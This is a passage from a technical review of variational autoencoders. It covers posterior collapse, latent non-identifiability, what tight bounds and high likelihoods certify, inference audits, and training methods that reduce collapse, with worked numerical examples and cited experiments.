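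Their decoder is linear except that it shrinks each output towards zero by a small amount α and sets outputs within α of zero to exactly zero. If the latent starts to influence the output slightly, the decoder removes almost all of that influence. The KL term still penalizes the information in the latent, so the bound falls. The collapsed state is therefore a local optimum for any α above zero, although other parameter values reconstruct both points perfectly. The threshold of Li and colleagues guarantees escape from collapse only for decoders that can respond in proportion to a small signal.

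Dai and colleagues argue that depth creates a similar problem in practice. They trained plain autoencoders, which have no KL term, with 1 to 10 hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST. The reconstruction error fell with depth and then rose. A deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can, so they attribute the rise to optimisation getting stuck.

A VAE that reconstructs poorly learns a high noise variance. Dai and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any decoder that uses its latents has a finite noise level above which the collapsed solution has a better bound. A deep network that reconstructs badly may therefore learn a noise variance high enough for collapse to give the better bound. In VAEs trained on photographs of faces, deeper networks did have more latents with posteriors nearly as wide as the prior. This is only an association, because the experiment did not vary reconstruction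 error separately from depth.

The poor reconstruction behind this kind of collapse starts in autoencoders that do no probabilistic inference, so the collapse is not adaptation to q. Gradually increasing the weight of the KL term sometimes fails to prevent it because the KL term was not what stopped the network from reconstructing well.

### When collapse can be the best solution

Yacoby and colleagues conclude that collapse cannot be the global optimum of the ELBO when the data are not Gaussian and the decoder is flexible with Gaussian noise. If such a decoder ignores z, p(x) is a single Gaussian, which cannot match non-Gaussian data.

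The stability calculation supports them when the noise variance is correct. The variance of the data is then the noise variance plus whatever variation the latents produce, so the largest eigenvalue exceeds the noise variance and a flexible decoder can improve on collapse. The limit fails if the noise variance is set too high, and it doesn't cover autoregressive decoders, which can fit non-Gaussian data without latents. Restricting the decoder can also make collapse optimal, according to *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020), an earlier paper from the same line of work.

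The likely explanation therefore depends on the decoder. Full collapse suggests that optimisation failed in a flexible image model with learned Gaussian noise, but it may be optimal under the objective in a text model with a strong autoregressive decoder.

### Why perfect inference does not prevent collapse

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) proved in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the latent is non-identifiable at the fitted parameters, meaning that p(x|z) for the observed data is the same for every z.

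The proof uses only Bayes' rule. The posterior is proportional to the prior times p(x|z), so it equals the prior exactly when p(x|z) doesn't vary with z. This condition concerns one fitted model, whereas identifiability usually concerns whether the data could determine the parameters.

One example uses data from two separate clusters. In the model, z chooses one of two groups, a second latent w is drawn from that group's distribution, and a flexible decoder turns w into x. One maximum-likelihood solution matches the groups to the real clusters, so z can be inferred from x. In another, the two groups have identical distributions and the decoder produces both clusters from w alone, so the likelihood is just as high but z carries no information about x.

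When inference is exact, the bound favours neither of these solutions. If q is imperfect and makes larger errors in the first, the bound will favour the second, so the preference described by Chen and colleagues can determine which solution is chosen. When the data contain only one cluster, the two groups should be identical and an empty z is correct.

Wang and colleagues also fitted probabilistic PCA with a sampling method that needs no variational approximation, and the posterior still approached the prior as the noise increased. In their experiments on text, ordinary VAEs had a KL divergence of 0.0 on all three datasets despite a flexible variational family.

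They infer that collapse arises mainly from the model and the data, not from inference or optimisation. The theorem alone does not establish this, because it describes the parameters at which collapse occurs, and a lagging encoder or a preference for small gaps can lead training to those parameters. As they acknowledge, the theorem also leaves out the case in which q equals the prior but the exact posterior does not. He et al. saw this case early in training, just before the model posterior collapsed too.

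### The older problem of factor indeterminacy

Peeters argued in June 2026 that collapse is a modern form of a problem psychologists have debated since the 1920s. In 1927 Charles Spearman published a book on general intelligence, a single factor that he inferred from correlated test scores. Wilson, reviewing the book, pointed out that many different factors could be constructed to fill this role. In the 1930s Piaggio showed that the scores determine only part of the factor.

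In the linear example, the data determine 87.5% of the first latent's variance, 50% of the second's and none of the third's. Collapse is the extreme case, in which the data determine none of a latent's variance. Peeters concludes that collapse is pervasive in deep generative models and does not result from how people train them.

This explains why latents can remain uncertain when the parameters are known and inference is exact. It explains less well why latents become completely empty, because Peeters takes the parameters as given and assumes that every factor affects the observations. Training can produce parameters that make this assumption false.

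The two problems also respond differently to more data per case. Additional test scores determine a factor more precisely if the scores depend on it. A longer text may not determine the latents of an autoregressive decoder more precisely, because the decoder can predict later words from earlier ones.

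## What a tight bound and a high likelihood certify

Posterior collapse is easy to spot because the KL divergence from q to the prior is close to zero. But latents that carry a lot of information can still be wrong, even when the bound is tight and the likelihood is high.

### What the two measurements support

A small inference gap means q is close to the model posterior at the current parameters. Measuring the gap requires a separate estimate of log p(x), because the ELBO also rises when the model fits the data better.

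Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin (2022) prove in *Variational Bayes in State Space Models* that variational estimates converge to the correct parameters if the gap per observation, evaluated at the correct parameters, shrinks to zero as data accumulate. That gap would tell us most about the parameters, but practitioners can measure only the gap at the fitted parameters. In the earlier one-parameter example, the gap was 0.158 nats at the true noise variance and 0.008 nats at the wrong value that training reached, so the measured gap would have been falsely reassuring.

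A high likelihood on held-out data is evidence that the model fits the data. The average log-likelihood over the data distribution equals the negative entropy of the data minus the KL divergence from the data distribution to p(x), so it is highest when the two distributions match. Nobody knows the entropy of photographs or English text, so we can use the log-likelihood to rank models but not to tell how far the best one is from a perfect fit. A high held-out ELBO is also evidence of fit, because the log-likelihood is at least as high.

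The test set also has to be large enough to reveal the harm from inaccurate inference. In state-space models, the harm to forecasts is often small, but Frazier and colleagues found that it became meaningful in some settings over long evaluation periods.

### Relabelling the latents

Let T be an invertible relabelling of the latent values that preserves the prior, so that if z follows p(z), T(z) does too. Build a second model whose decoder applies T first:

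p′(x|z) = p(x|T(z))

The marginal likelihood averages the decoder over the prior, and T(z) has the same distribution as z, so for every x

p′(x) = E[p(x|T(z))] = E[p(x|z)] = p(x)

Undoing T on a sample from the first model's posterior gives a sample from the second model's posterior. If we also undo T on the encoder's samples, the inference gap stays the same for every x, because applying one invertible relabelling to two distributions does not change the KL divergence between them. The two systems therefore have equal likelihoods, gaps and ELBOs on any dataset, but different posteriors over z.

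The proof assumes that the relabelled q still belongs to the variational family. A mean-field Gaussian is generally no longer mean-field after a rotation, which is why the bound could be higher for one rotation than for others in the two-cause example.

If training also learns the prior, there is even more freedom. Take any encoder and define the joint distribution

p(x,z) = p_data(x) q(z|x)

For any encoder q, even one whose outputs are random, there is a model whose marginal is the data distribution and whose posterior is q. If the prior and decoder are flexible enough to represent that model, the encoder performs exact inference in a model that fits the data perfectly.

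### One source and two answers

Let z indicate whether a claim is true and x whether a source asserts it. The source asserts 60% of the claims put to it, and nobody records which are true. The table shows three models of this source, each with exact inference.

| | First model | Second model | First model, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of truth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Assertion rate if true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
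| Assertion rate if false | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.9 |
| Predicted assertion rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P(true given asserted) | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| P(true given not asserted) | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Average ELBO (nats) | −0.673 | −0.673 | −0.673 |
| Information x gives about z (nats) | 0.205 | 0.054 | 0.205 |

An asserted claim is probably true under the first model and probably false under the second, although in both the source is more likely to assert a true claim than a false one. The models have three parameters, but the data provide only one number. For any probability we choose, the construction above gives a perfectly fitting model in which an asserted claim has that probability of being true. Knowing that half of all claims are true would narrow the range, but only to between 0.17 and 0.83.

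A *proper scoring rule* scores probability forecasts so that the true probability has the best expected score. The log score used in maximum likelihood is one example. All three models forecast an assertion with probability 0.6, so each scores ln 0.6 when the source asserts a claim and ln 0.4 when it does not. Any other scoring rule would also give them equal scores, because it uses only the forecast for x and the observed x. A proper rule makes 0.6 the best forecast, but it does not constrain how true and false claims combine to produce that probability.

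Scoring the models' predictions of z would distinguish them. Suppose the first model is correct and someone checks whether each claim in a sample is true. The average log score would be −0.49 for the first model and −0.76 for the second. At that rate, about 11 checked claims would typically favour the first model by 20 to 1.

Some statisticians use Bayesian model comparison to choose between explanations that fit equally well. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) discusses the irregular orbit of Mercury, which several theories could explain. General relativity allows few other orbits, so it gives the observed one a higher probability than its more adjustable rivals do. This form of Occam's razor works only when the theories differ in what else they could have predicted. The models in the table all agree on the probability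 of every possible sequence of assertions, so this comparison can't separate them. If we instead put a prior on their parameters, the data narrow the parameters to combinations that predict 0.6, but don't change the relative odds of those combinations.

### Beyond Gaussian latents

Rotation leaves a Gaussian prior unchanged but would alter most others. Switching to another prior with independent latents still does not determine the latents uniquely. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any prior with two or more independent continuous latents, infinitely many relabellings preserve the prior and make every new latent depend on every old one.

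Their construction replaces each latent with its percentile, converts the percentiles to standard normal values, rotates those values, and then reverses the first two steps. For two latents distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation (with a change of sign) sends the point (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.82). Changing the first original latent from 0.9 to 0.5 then moves both new latents from about 0.82 to 0.5. A sufficiently flexible decoder can undo the relabelling, so p(x) stays the same.

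Locatello and colleagues conclude that no method can recover separate factors from unlabelled data without inductive biases that suit the data. Inductive biases are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. The theorem covers arbitrary decoders, so it does not rule out proofs that restrict the decoder, such as the one by Simon and colleagues for orthogonal effects.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using six variants of the VAE objective, six strengths of each variant's added penalty, and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%.

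They then looked for a way to identify the good runs without labels, but the ELBO, the reconstruction error and the KL divergence to the prior had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Settings also transferred poorly between datasets. When they chose settings by their score on one dataset and tested them on another with the same score, the chosen model matched or beat a randomly selected one in only 59.3% of trials. When they changed both the dataset and the score, the figure was 54.9%.

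All these models had mean-field Gaussian encoders, which favour decoders with orthogonal columns, but the results varied widely between seeds. The factors in these images may not have orthogonal effects, or training may have stopped at different local optima. The scores are also imperfect. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, reports that they do not always identify the same models as disentangled.

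### Equal bounds with different amounts of information

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) calls the two terms in the computational form of the ELBO the *rate* (the average KL divergence from q to the prior) and the *distortion* (the average reconstruction loss). The negative ELBO is their sum, so the bound does not change if using the latents more adds one nat to the rate and removes one from the distortion. With unlimited flexibility, the best models lie on a line where rate and distortion add up to the entropy of the data. At one end the decoder ignores z, and at the other z encodes everything about x. In the source example, the rates are 0.205 and 0.054 nats and the distortions are 0.468 and 0.619, so both sums are 0.673 nats.

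They demonstrated this with data generated from a binary latent that shared 0.5 nats of information with the observation. Training on the ELBO produced a model that fitted the data almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. When they minimised distortion while holding the rate near 0.5 nats, the model fitted equally well and its latent space had two clusters, close to the true 70:30 split. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

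On MNIST, they trained one design (a simple encoder, an autoregressive decoder and a flexible prior) with different weights β on the KL term.

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | ELBO (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 |

The ELBOs in the top two rows differ by only 0.3 nats. The first model did not use its latents and reconstructed an 8 as a 3, while the second preserved the digit and its stroke width. On Omniglot, 14 models had ELBOs within about 0.8 nats of the best, but their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

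Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately. This would reveal an empty latent, but a high rate does not show that the latent represents what it is labeled as representing. In the source example, the first model and its swapped version have the same rate. The researchers also took the 0.5-nat target in the synthetic experiment from the true generating process, which would normally be unknown.

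### Three independent sources

More sources can supply the missing information, because their pattern of agreement depends on z. Suppose that three sources assess each claim, and that their assertions are independent given whether the claim is true. If all three behave like the source in the first model, 37.8% of claims are asserted by all three. If they behave like the source in the second, the figure is 26.2%. Each source still asserts 60% of claims under either model, but the joint counts distinguish the models.

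To see how the counts determine the parameters, let π be the proportion of true claims and d₁, d₂ and d₃ each source's assertion rate for true claims minus its rate for false ones. The covariance between sources i and j is

π(1−π) dᵢdⱼ

and the average product of all three sources' deviations from their own means is

π(1−π)(1−2π) d₁d₂d₃

Square the second quantity and divide it by the product of the three covariances. The d's cancel, leaving

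(1−2π)² / [π(1−π)]

For three sources like the second model's, each covariance is 0.0225 and the triple product is 0.00506, so the ratio is 2.25. This gives π = 0.2 or π = 0.8, and the assertion rates follow from the covariances and the means. The two solutions are the same model with "true" and "false" exchanged. We could choose between them by assuming that sources assert true claims more often than false ones.

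*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) derives the general result from Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables. With r latent classes, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no observations are enough to identify the parameters up to swapped labels, except for a set of parameter values of measure zero. Here ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so three observations are enough for two classes, and five are enough for three or four. For two classes and three sources, the exceptions are cases where one class is empty or some source asserts true and false claims at the same rate.

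Counting parameters does not establish whether they can be recovered from the data. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four yes-or-no observations. It has 14 parameters, and the distribution of the observations has 15 free probabilities, but the parameters cannot be recovered because the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions.

Cases close to an exception also matter in practice. If two sources each assert 61% of true claims and 59% of false ones, and half of all claims are true, their covariance is 0.0001. Distinguishing that from zero would take roughly 20 million claims.

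The theorem assumes that the number of classes is known and that the sources are independent within each class. Data from three sources can barely test these assumptions, because the model has seven parameters and the data supply seven free probabilities. Some patterns would still contradict them, such as three negative covariances. With a fourth source, the model has nine parameters for 15 free probabilities, which leaves six constraints to check.

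Passing those checks would not show that the two classes are true and false claims. Suppose that half of all claims appear in press releases, and each source independently asserts 90% of those and 30% of the rest, whether or not they are true. The data would match the first model exactly, however many sources we added. If all three sources asserted a claim, the fitted model would give it a 96% chance of belonging to the class labelled "true", but that class would consist of the claims in press releases.

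Individual claims can remain uncertain even when the parameters and classes are right, as latent factors do in Peeters's analysis. In the first model, a claim that two of the three sources assert and the third does not has a 0.56 probability of being true.

### An additional observed variable

The relabelling proof works only if T preserves the prior. If the prior changes with something we observe, such as the time or a class label, one T has to preserve all the priors at once. For example, two independent Gaussian latents might both have variance 1 in the morning, but variances of 4 and 1 in the afternoon. A 45-degree rotation preserves the morning prior. In the afternoon it gives the new latents a covariance of magnitude 1.5, which violates the assumption that they are independent. If only the means changed, the rotation would still be allowed.

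Khemakhem and colleagues prove a general version. The data determine the latents up to their order and a separate transformation of each one if the latents are independent given the additional variable, their distributions vary enough with it, the decoder is one-to-one and stays the same throughout, and further technical conditions hold. Their theorem for VAEs also requires the variational family to contain the model posterior. In a synthetic test with five latents and 40 time segments, their method's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE and two disentanglement methods failed on the same data.

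The published paper extended the theorem to discrete observations, but the authors later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Assertions are discrete, and adding a variable does not solve the problem in the example with one source. If we sort the claims into ten topics with different proportions of true claims, the data supply ten assertion rates, but there are twelve unknowns, namely the ten proportions and the source's two assertion rates.

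We can partly test these assumptions with the data. We can check whether the observations change with the additional variable, and a poor fit in some segments would count against a shared decoder. A good fit would not prove that the latents are independent or that the decoder is constant, since a different model might fit equally well.

In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) take a related approach to records of disaster losses, which depend on both the true damage and local reporting practices. They first train a VAE on proxies, such as sensor readings, that they assume reporting practices do not affect. They then freeze the resulting latents and train a second VAE to explain the remaining differences in reported losses with a binary bias variable.

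We still need an assumption to determine the direction of the bias. Suppose two groups of counties have similar sensor readings but report average losses of $80 million and $100 million. Either the first group under-reports by $20 million or the second over-reports by the same amount. In their simulations, Vishnubhatla and colleagues assume that bias never lowers the reported figure. They drop that assumption in their case study of real disasters, but still assume that reporting bias doesn't affect the proxies.

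### Restrictions on the prior and decoder

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, show that the model can be identified without an additional variable. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians with an unknown number of components, and their decoder is piecewise affine (made of linear pieces), as in networks built from ReLU units. If the decoder is also continuous and one-to-one, the data determine the prior and decoder up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift). If the latents are also independent within each component and their variances change by different ratios between two components, only the latents' order, scale and origin remain undetermined.

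Each restriction is necessary. Identification fails with an arbitrary prior or an arbitrary decoder. It also fails for the two-to-one decoder |z|, because mixtures centred at −2, −1 and 3 and at −2, 1 and 3 produce the same distribution of |z|, although no shift or rescaling turns one mixture into the other. With a single standard Gaussian prior, as in the usual VAE, the decoder is determined only up to a rotation or reflection.

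Data fit is a weak test of these restrictions, because the models that satisfy them can approximate any distribution. Even if the true decoder were curved, a network with enough linear pieces could fit the data as closely as we liked. Kivva and colleagues acknowledge that the piecewise affine assumption may not describe real problems. They also note that their theorems concern the likelihood, whereas training maximises the ELBO.

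Researchers tested stability by training a model ten times on MNIST and comparing the latents from different runs. The average correlation was about 0.7 on one version of their score and above 0.9 on another. Agreement between runs shows that training is repeatable, but the runs can agree on the wrong latents. In the two-cause example, every run that reached the optimum would find the same rotated latents, up to order and sign.

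### Audits of inference

Annealed importance sampling, which Cremer and colleagues used to measure the gap, is one of several methods that check inference more rigorously than the ELBO does. *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes how each sample accumulates a weight as it moves from the prior to the posterior. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x), but its logarithm tends to be too low by an unknown amount.

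Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, also run annealed importance sampling backwards from an exact posterior sample. The backward estimate tends to be too high and the forward estimate too low, so the true value probably lies between them. Exact posterior samples are usually unavailable, but we have one for any observation we simulate ourselves, because if we draw z from the prior and then x from the decoder, z is an exact sample from the posterior given x. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, used this method to validate annealed importance sampling for neural decoders.

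The guarantee therefore covers data that the model generates, and the estimates may be less accurate for real data that look different. Even a perfect estimate would only give the current model's p(x), which for an asserted claim is 0.6 under all three models in the table.

Simulation-based calibration also starts by drawing z from the prior and x from the decoder. It then draws several values from q(z|x) and records where the original z ranks among them. If q is exact, each rank comes up about equally often over many repetitions. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) presents this as a way to validate algorithms within a given joint distribution of parameters and data. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that fitting the model repeatedly takes a lot of computation, but a trained encoder avoids most of it because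 it needs only one pass per simulated observation.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of what to rank affects which errors the check can detect. For example, an encoder that ignores x and always returns the prior produces uniform ranks for z. Ranking p(x|z) as well would reveal the error, because the z that generated x tends to assign x a higher likelihood than draws from the prior do.

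This check uses no real observations. In the second model of the source, 20% of simulated claims are true, and an encoder that outputs 0.30 for asserted claims and 0.05 for the rest is perfectly calibrated on these simulated claims. The first model's encoder is just as well calibrated on the first model's simulations.

The Pareto k diagnostic uses real observations. For an observation x, it draws latent values from q and computes the ratio p(x,z)/q(z|x) for each draw. If q is exact, every ratio equals p(x). If q is too narrow, a few draws from its tails have very large ratios. The diagnostic fits a Pareto distribution to the largest ratios and reports its shape parameter, k, which is higher when extreme ratios are more common. Statisticians commonly treat a k above about 0.7 as a warning. A low k can be misleading if q covers only one of two well-separated peaks in the posterior, because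 the ratios are then nearly constant wherever q places its samples.

The diagnostic can also favour a model that has adapted to q. If q is a Gaussian with the correct mean but too small a variance, k approaches 1 minus the ratio of q's variance to the model posterior's variance as the number of draws grows. In the one-parameter example, q has variance 0.2. The posterior variance is 0.5 under the true model, which gives a k of 0.6, and 0.24 under the wrong model that training produced, which gives a k of 0.16.

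## Methods that reduce the effect, and what each leaves unsolved

The checks in the last section measure inference error after training. Other methods act during training to keep that error from affecting the model. How well each works depends on the distribution of latent values over which it averages the decoder's update. If that distribution is the model posterior, the update follows the likelihood gradient, which does not favor models whose posteriors are easier to approximate. With any other distribution, the update can still partly favor such models.

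Removing the incentive does not resolve the ambiguity in the data. In the two-cause example, exact inference would give every rotation the same bound, so training would stay at whichever rotation it started from, whether or not that rotation matched the true causes.

### More flexible inference

The invertible transformations that Cremer and colleagues added to q form a normalizing flow. Each transformation divides the density by the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant, so designers choose functions whose determinants are easy to compute. In one version, a network uses half the latents to rescale and shift the other half, and then the halves swap roles. Adding auxiliary random variables to q lowers the bound by a further KL divergence, though the extra flexibility can outweigh this loss.

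If the variational family contained the posterior of every decoder that training might reach, and the encoder could always find it, there would be no incentive to change the decoder to make inference easier. A richer family that falls short of this usually weakens the incentive, but the two-chain example showed that it can also increase the bias in some parameters. A richer family directly improves inference accuracy, and it also improves data fit if training had been reducing fit to get simpler posteriors.

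A larger encoder reduces the amortization gap but not the approximation gap. When Cremer and colleagues enlarged the encoder of their flexible models, the amortization gap fell from 1.41 to 0.75 nats on MNIST and from 4.66 to 3.76 on Fashion-MNIST, while the approximation gaps barely changed.

Refining q for each data point before updating the decoder, as Shu and colleagues did, reduces the same gap. They still train the encoder on its own unrefined bound. They also keep the samples from the intermediate refinement steps, which earlier methods discarded, and average their importance weights. Even perfect refinement leaves the approximation gap, which alone caused the bias in the one-parameter example.

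Refinement greatly improved the fit on SVHN, but the benefit varies. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) used a related method as a baseline and measured the share of latents in use. That share stayed at 13% on Fashion-MNIST, rose from 6% to 9% on Omniglot, and rose from 47% to 67% on photographs of faces.

### Importance-weighted bounds

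Another approach draws K latent values from q for each observation and averages their importance weights, p(x,z)/q(z|x), before taking the logarithm:

L_K = E[ log ( (1/K) Σₖ p(x,zₖ)/q(zₖ|x) ) ]

With K = 1, this bound is the ELBO. The average of the K weights has expected value p(x) for any K, but it is less noisy when K is larger. Noise in the average pulls its expected logarithm below log p(x), so the bound rises towards log p(x) as K grows.

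Shu and colleagues explain that this, in effect, makes the decoder's update use a resampled distribution, obtained by drawing K values from q and keeping one with probability proportional to its weight. In the clinic example, the encoder gives the feverish patient a 0.30 probability of flu, while the model posterior gives 0.47. Resampling moves the encoder's probability towards the posterior's.

| Samples K | Gap below log p(x) (nats) | Probability of flu used in the decoder's update |
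|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.47 |

If the weight has finite variance, the gap for large K is roughly that variance divided by 2K p(x)². The gap still depends on the model, so the incentive to change the model weakens but does not disappear. In the one-parameter example, the weights have infinite variance at the true noise level and finite variance at the wrong level that ELBO training reached. Extra samples therefore close the gap more slowly for the true model than for the wrong one.

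Yacoby and colleagues found that 20 samples were still too few to recover the Figure-8 distribution fully. On the Clusters data, importance weighting did recover the distribution, but the learned model had simpler posteriors than the true one, so it did not recover the original relation between latents and observations. Importance weighting also removed the apparent advantage of extra latents on the five-dimensional version of Clusters. The negative bound was 4.287 with the correct single latent, 4.298 with two and 4.295 with three, all within the reported uncertainty.

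Increasing K has a cost for the encoder. As L_K approaches log p(x), which does not depend on the encoder, the encoder's expected gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The noise in the usual gradient estimate shrinks only as 1/√K. The decoder's expected gradient approaches the likelihood gradient, which is generally not zero, while its noise also shrinks as 1/√K. Averaging M independent estimates divides the noise in both gradients by √M. The signal-to-noise ratios therefore scale as

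encoder: √(M/K)  decoder: √(MK)

Rainforth and colleagues derived these rates in *Tighter Variational Bounds Are Not Necessarily Better* (2018). Quadrupling K doubles the decoder's ratio and halves the encoder's. Restoring the encoder's ratio would take four times as many estimates, and so 16 times as many samples in total. The problem comes from the gradient estimator, not the bound. Tucker and colleagues avoid it with a different estimator in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018).

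### Separate updates for the encoder and the decoder

The extra encoder steps used by He and colleagues prevent the collapse that occurs when the encoder lags behind the decoder. But after the encoder catches up, the decoder still trains on the best q the encoder can produce, so the incentive created by a limited family remains. This is why extra steps did not remove the distortion on Figure-8. When Song and colleagues used extra steps as a baseline, the share of latents in use rose from 47% to 63% on faces but stayed at 6% on Omniglot.

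Reweighted wake-sleep, which Bornschein and Bengio introduced in 2014, gives the encoder a different objective. In its "sleep" update, the model samples z from the prior and x from the decoder, and the encoder learns to assign high probability to the z that produced x. This minimises the KL divergence from the model posterior to the encoder's distribution q, the reverse of the divergence in the ELBO. A "wake" update trains the encoder similarly on real data, using importance weights because the true latents are unknown.

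Reversing the divergence matters when a posterior has two peaks, as it does with the decoder |z|. The ELBO favours a narrow Gaussian on one peak, and resampling from it would almost never draw values near the other. The reversed divergence favours a broad Gaussian that covers both peaks, so resampling can draw values near each.

Reweighted wake-sleep trains the encoder and decoder with separate objectives, but its decoder update has the same form as in importance weighting. With a finite number of samples K, the update still averages over a distribution that differs from the posterior, so separating the objectives is not enough to remove the incentive to change the generative model instead of the inference. The sleep update also trains the encoder on data simulated from the generative model, which may differ greatly from the real data early in training.

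Premkumar and Lucioni instead try to sample from the model posterior before each decoder update. Their encoder, a diffusion model, proposes a latent value, which they then adjust repeatedly:

z ← z + Δ[−z + ∇ log p(x|z)] + √(2Δ) ε

Here Δ is a small step size and ε is standard Gaussian noise. The term −z pulls z towards the prior, and the gradient pulls it towards values that explain x. This process is called Langevin dynamics, and a long run with small enough steps produces samples from the posterior. The encoder learns to imitate these samples, and the decoder trains on them too. If the sampling were exact, this would be a version of exact EM, and training would not push the decoder to simplify the posterior.

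They typically take 10 steps and rely on the encoder to start near the right place. They also limit each component of the gradient to between −1 and 1, which they expect to have little effect on the final distribution. That seems doubtful when the prior and data together determine a latent precisely. If they determine it to within a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient reaches the limit only about 0.01 from the peak, and a long run with the limit would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7.

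Premkumar and Lucioni found that, at equal amounts of latent information, an ordinary VAE had slightly lower reconstruction error than their method. They suggest that their measure of latent information may overstate it, and that learning from samples may add error. In the toy example where x is z² plus noise, their decoder learned more of the quadratic term than the one trained with a Gaussian encoder. The diffusion encoder's posteriors were still nearly Gaussian, although it could represent the correct ones. The method removes the incentive in theory, but these experiments do not show that it recovers the true model.

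### Fixing the model in advance

Fixing the generative model before training q rules out the effect and makes the ELBO a fair way to compare inference methods. In the one-parameter example, fixing the noise variance at its true value would correct the mean of q but leave q too narrow, because the variational family has not changed. If the fixed model is wrong, more accurate inference would not correct it.

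People can also fix only the parts of the model they know. Yacoby and colleagues recommend basing the prior on domain knowledge, and setting the noise variance from expert knowledge or choosing it with an accurate estimate of the log-likelihood instead of the ELBO. For the Clusters data, a prior made of several Gaussians would let the decoder produce clusters without alternating between flat and steep stretches, which would simplify the posteriors without any loss of fit. Treating the components as real subtypes would still require outside evidence.

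### Objectives that keep latents in use

KL annealing multiplies the KL term in the ELBO by a weight that rises from near zero to one during training, so the decoder can start using the latents before the full penalty applies. Some versions repeat this cycle several times. Because the final objective is still the ELBO, annealing can help training avoid a poor local optimum but cannot change which model has the highest bound.

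The minimum-rate method "free bits" changes the objective so that it no longer rewards reducing a latent's KL term below a chosen floor. A related method, δ-VAE, restricts the distributions so that the term cannot fall below a minimum. But a positive KL term does not guarantee that the latent carries information. For example, an encoder that outputs a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 for every observation has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the standard normal prior, yet its output contains no information about x.

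Song and colleagues add a latent reconstruction loss. They draw z, decode it, encode the result, and penalise the squared distance between the encoder's mean and the original z. A low loss requires the decoder to give different outputs for different latent values. They increase the weight of this loss gradually because the networks could otherwise learn to reconstruct latents while ignoring the data. The table compares an ordinary VAE with one trained using the largest weight on the new loss and the usual KL weight.

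| Data | Loss | Latents in use | KL from q to prior (nats) | Estimated information about x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 13% | 7.10 | 3.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST | With latent reconstruction | 41% | 12.41 | 3.77 |
| Omniglot | Ordinary | 6% | 2.32 | 2.11 |
| Omniglot | With latent reconstruction | 86% | 7.84 | 3.32 |
| CelebA (faces) | Ordinary | 47% | 40.87 | 3.85 |
| CelebA (faces) | With latent reconstruction | 100% | 63.89 | 3.92 |

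The estimated information rose clearly only on Omniglot. On Fashion-MNIST it stayed between 3.77 and 3.99 for every method tested, even though the KL divergence ranged from about 7 to 67 nats, so the estimator may have reached a ceiling. None of these measures shows whether the model fits the data better or whether its latents are correct.

The latent reconstruction loss can even favour the wrong model. If the true decoder is |z|, no encoder can recover the sign of z, so the loss cannot fall below 1. With the equivalent one-to-one decoder from the earlier example, it can fall almost to zero. Adding this loss therefore strengthens the ELBO's existing bias toward the one-to-one decoder.

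*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) changes the noise that the decoder receives. An ordinary encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives μ + σε. In λ-VAE, the decoder receives μ + σ^λ ε, with λ at least 1, but the KL penalty is still computed from σ. If σ is 0.5 and λ is 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, but the penalty is calculated using 0.5. A formula sets λ separately for each latent, which tends to equalise σ across latents.

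With 30 latents, the strongest setting reduced the number of unused ones from 16 to 1 on MNIST and from 13 to 0 on Omniglot. But on Omniglot it also made images generated from the prior worse. A milder setting improved those images and kept 29 latents in use. On CIFAR-10 with an autoregressive decoder, the ordinary VAE left 378 of 512 latents unused and the new method left none, although the two models had nearly the same score.

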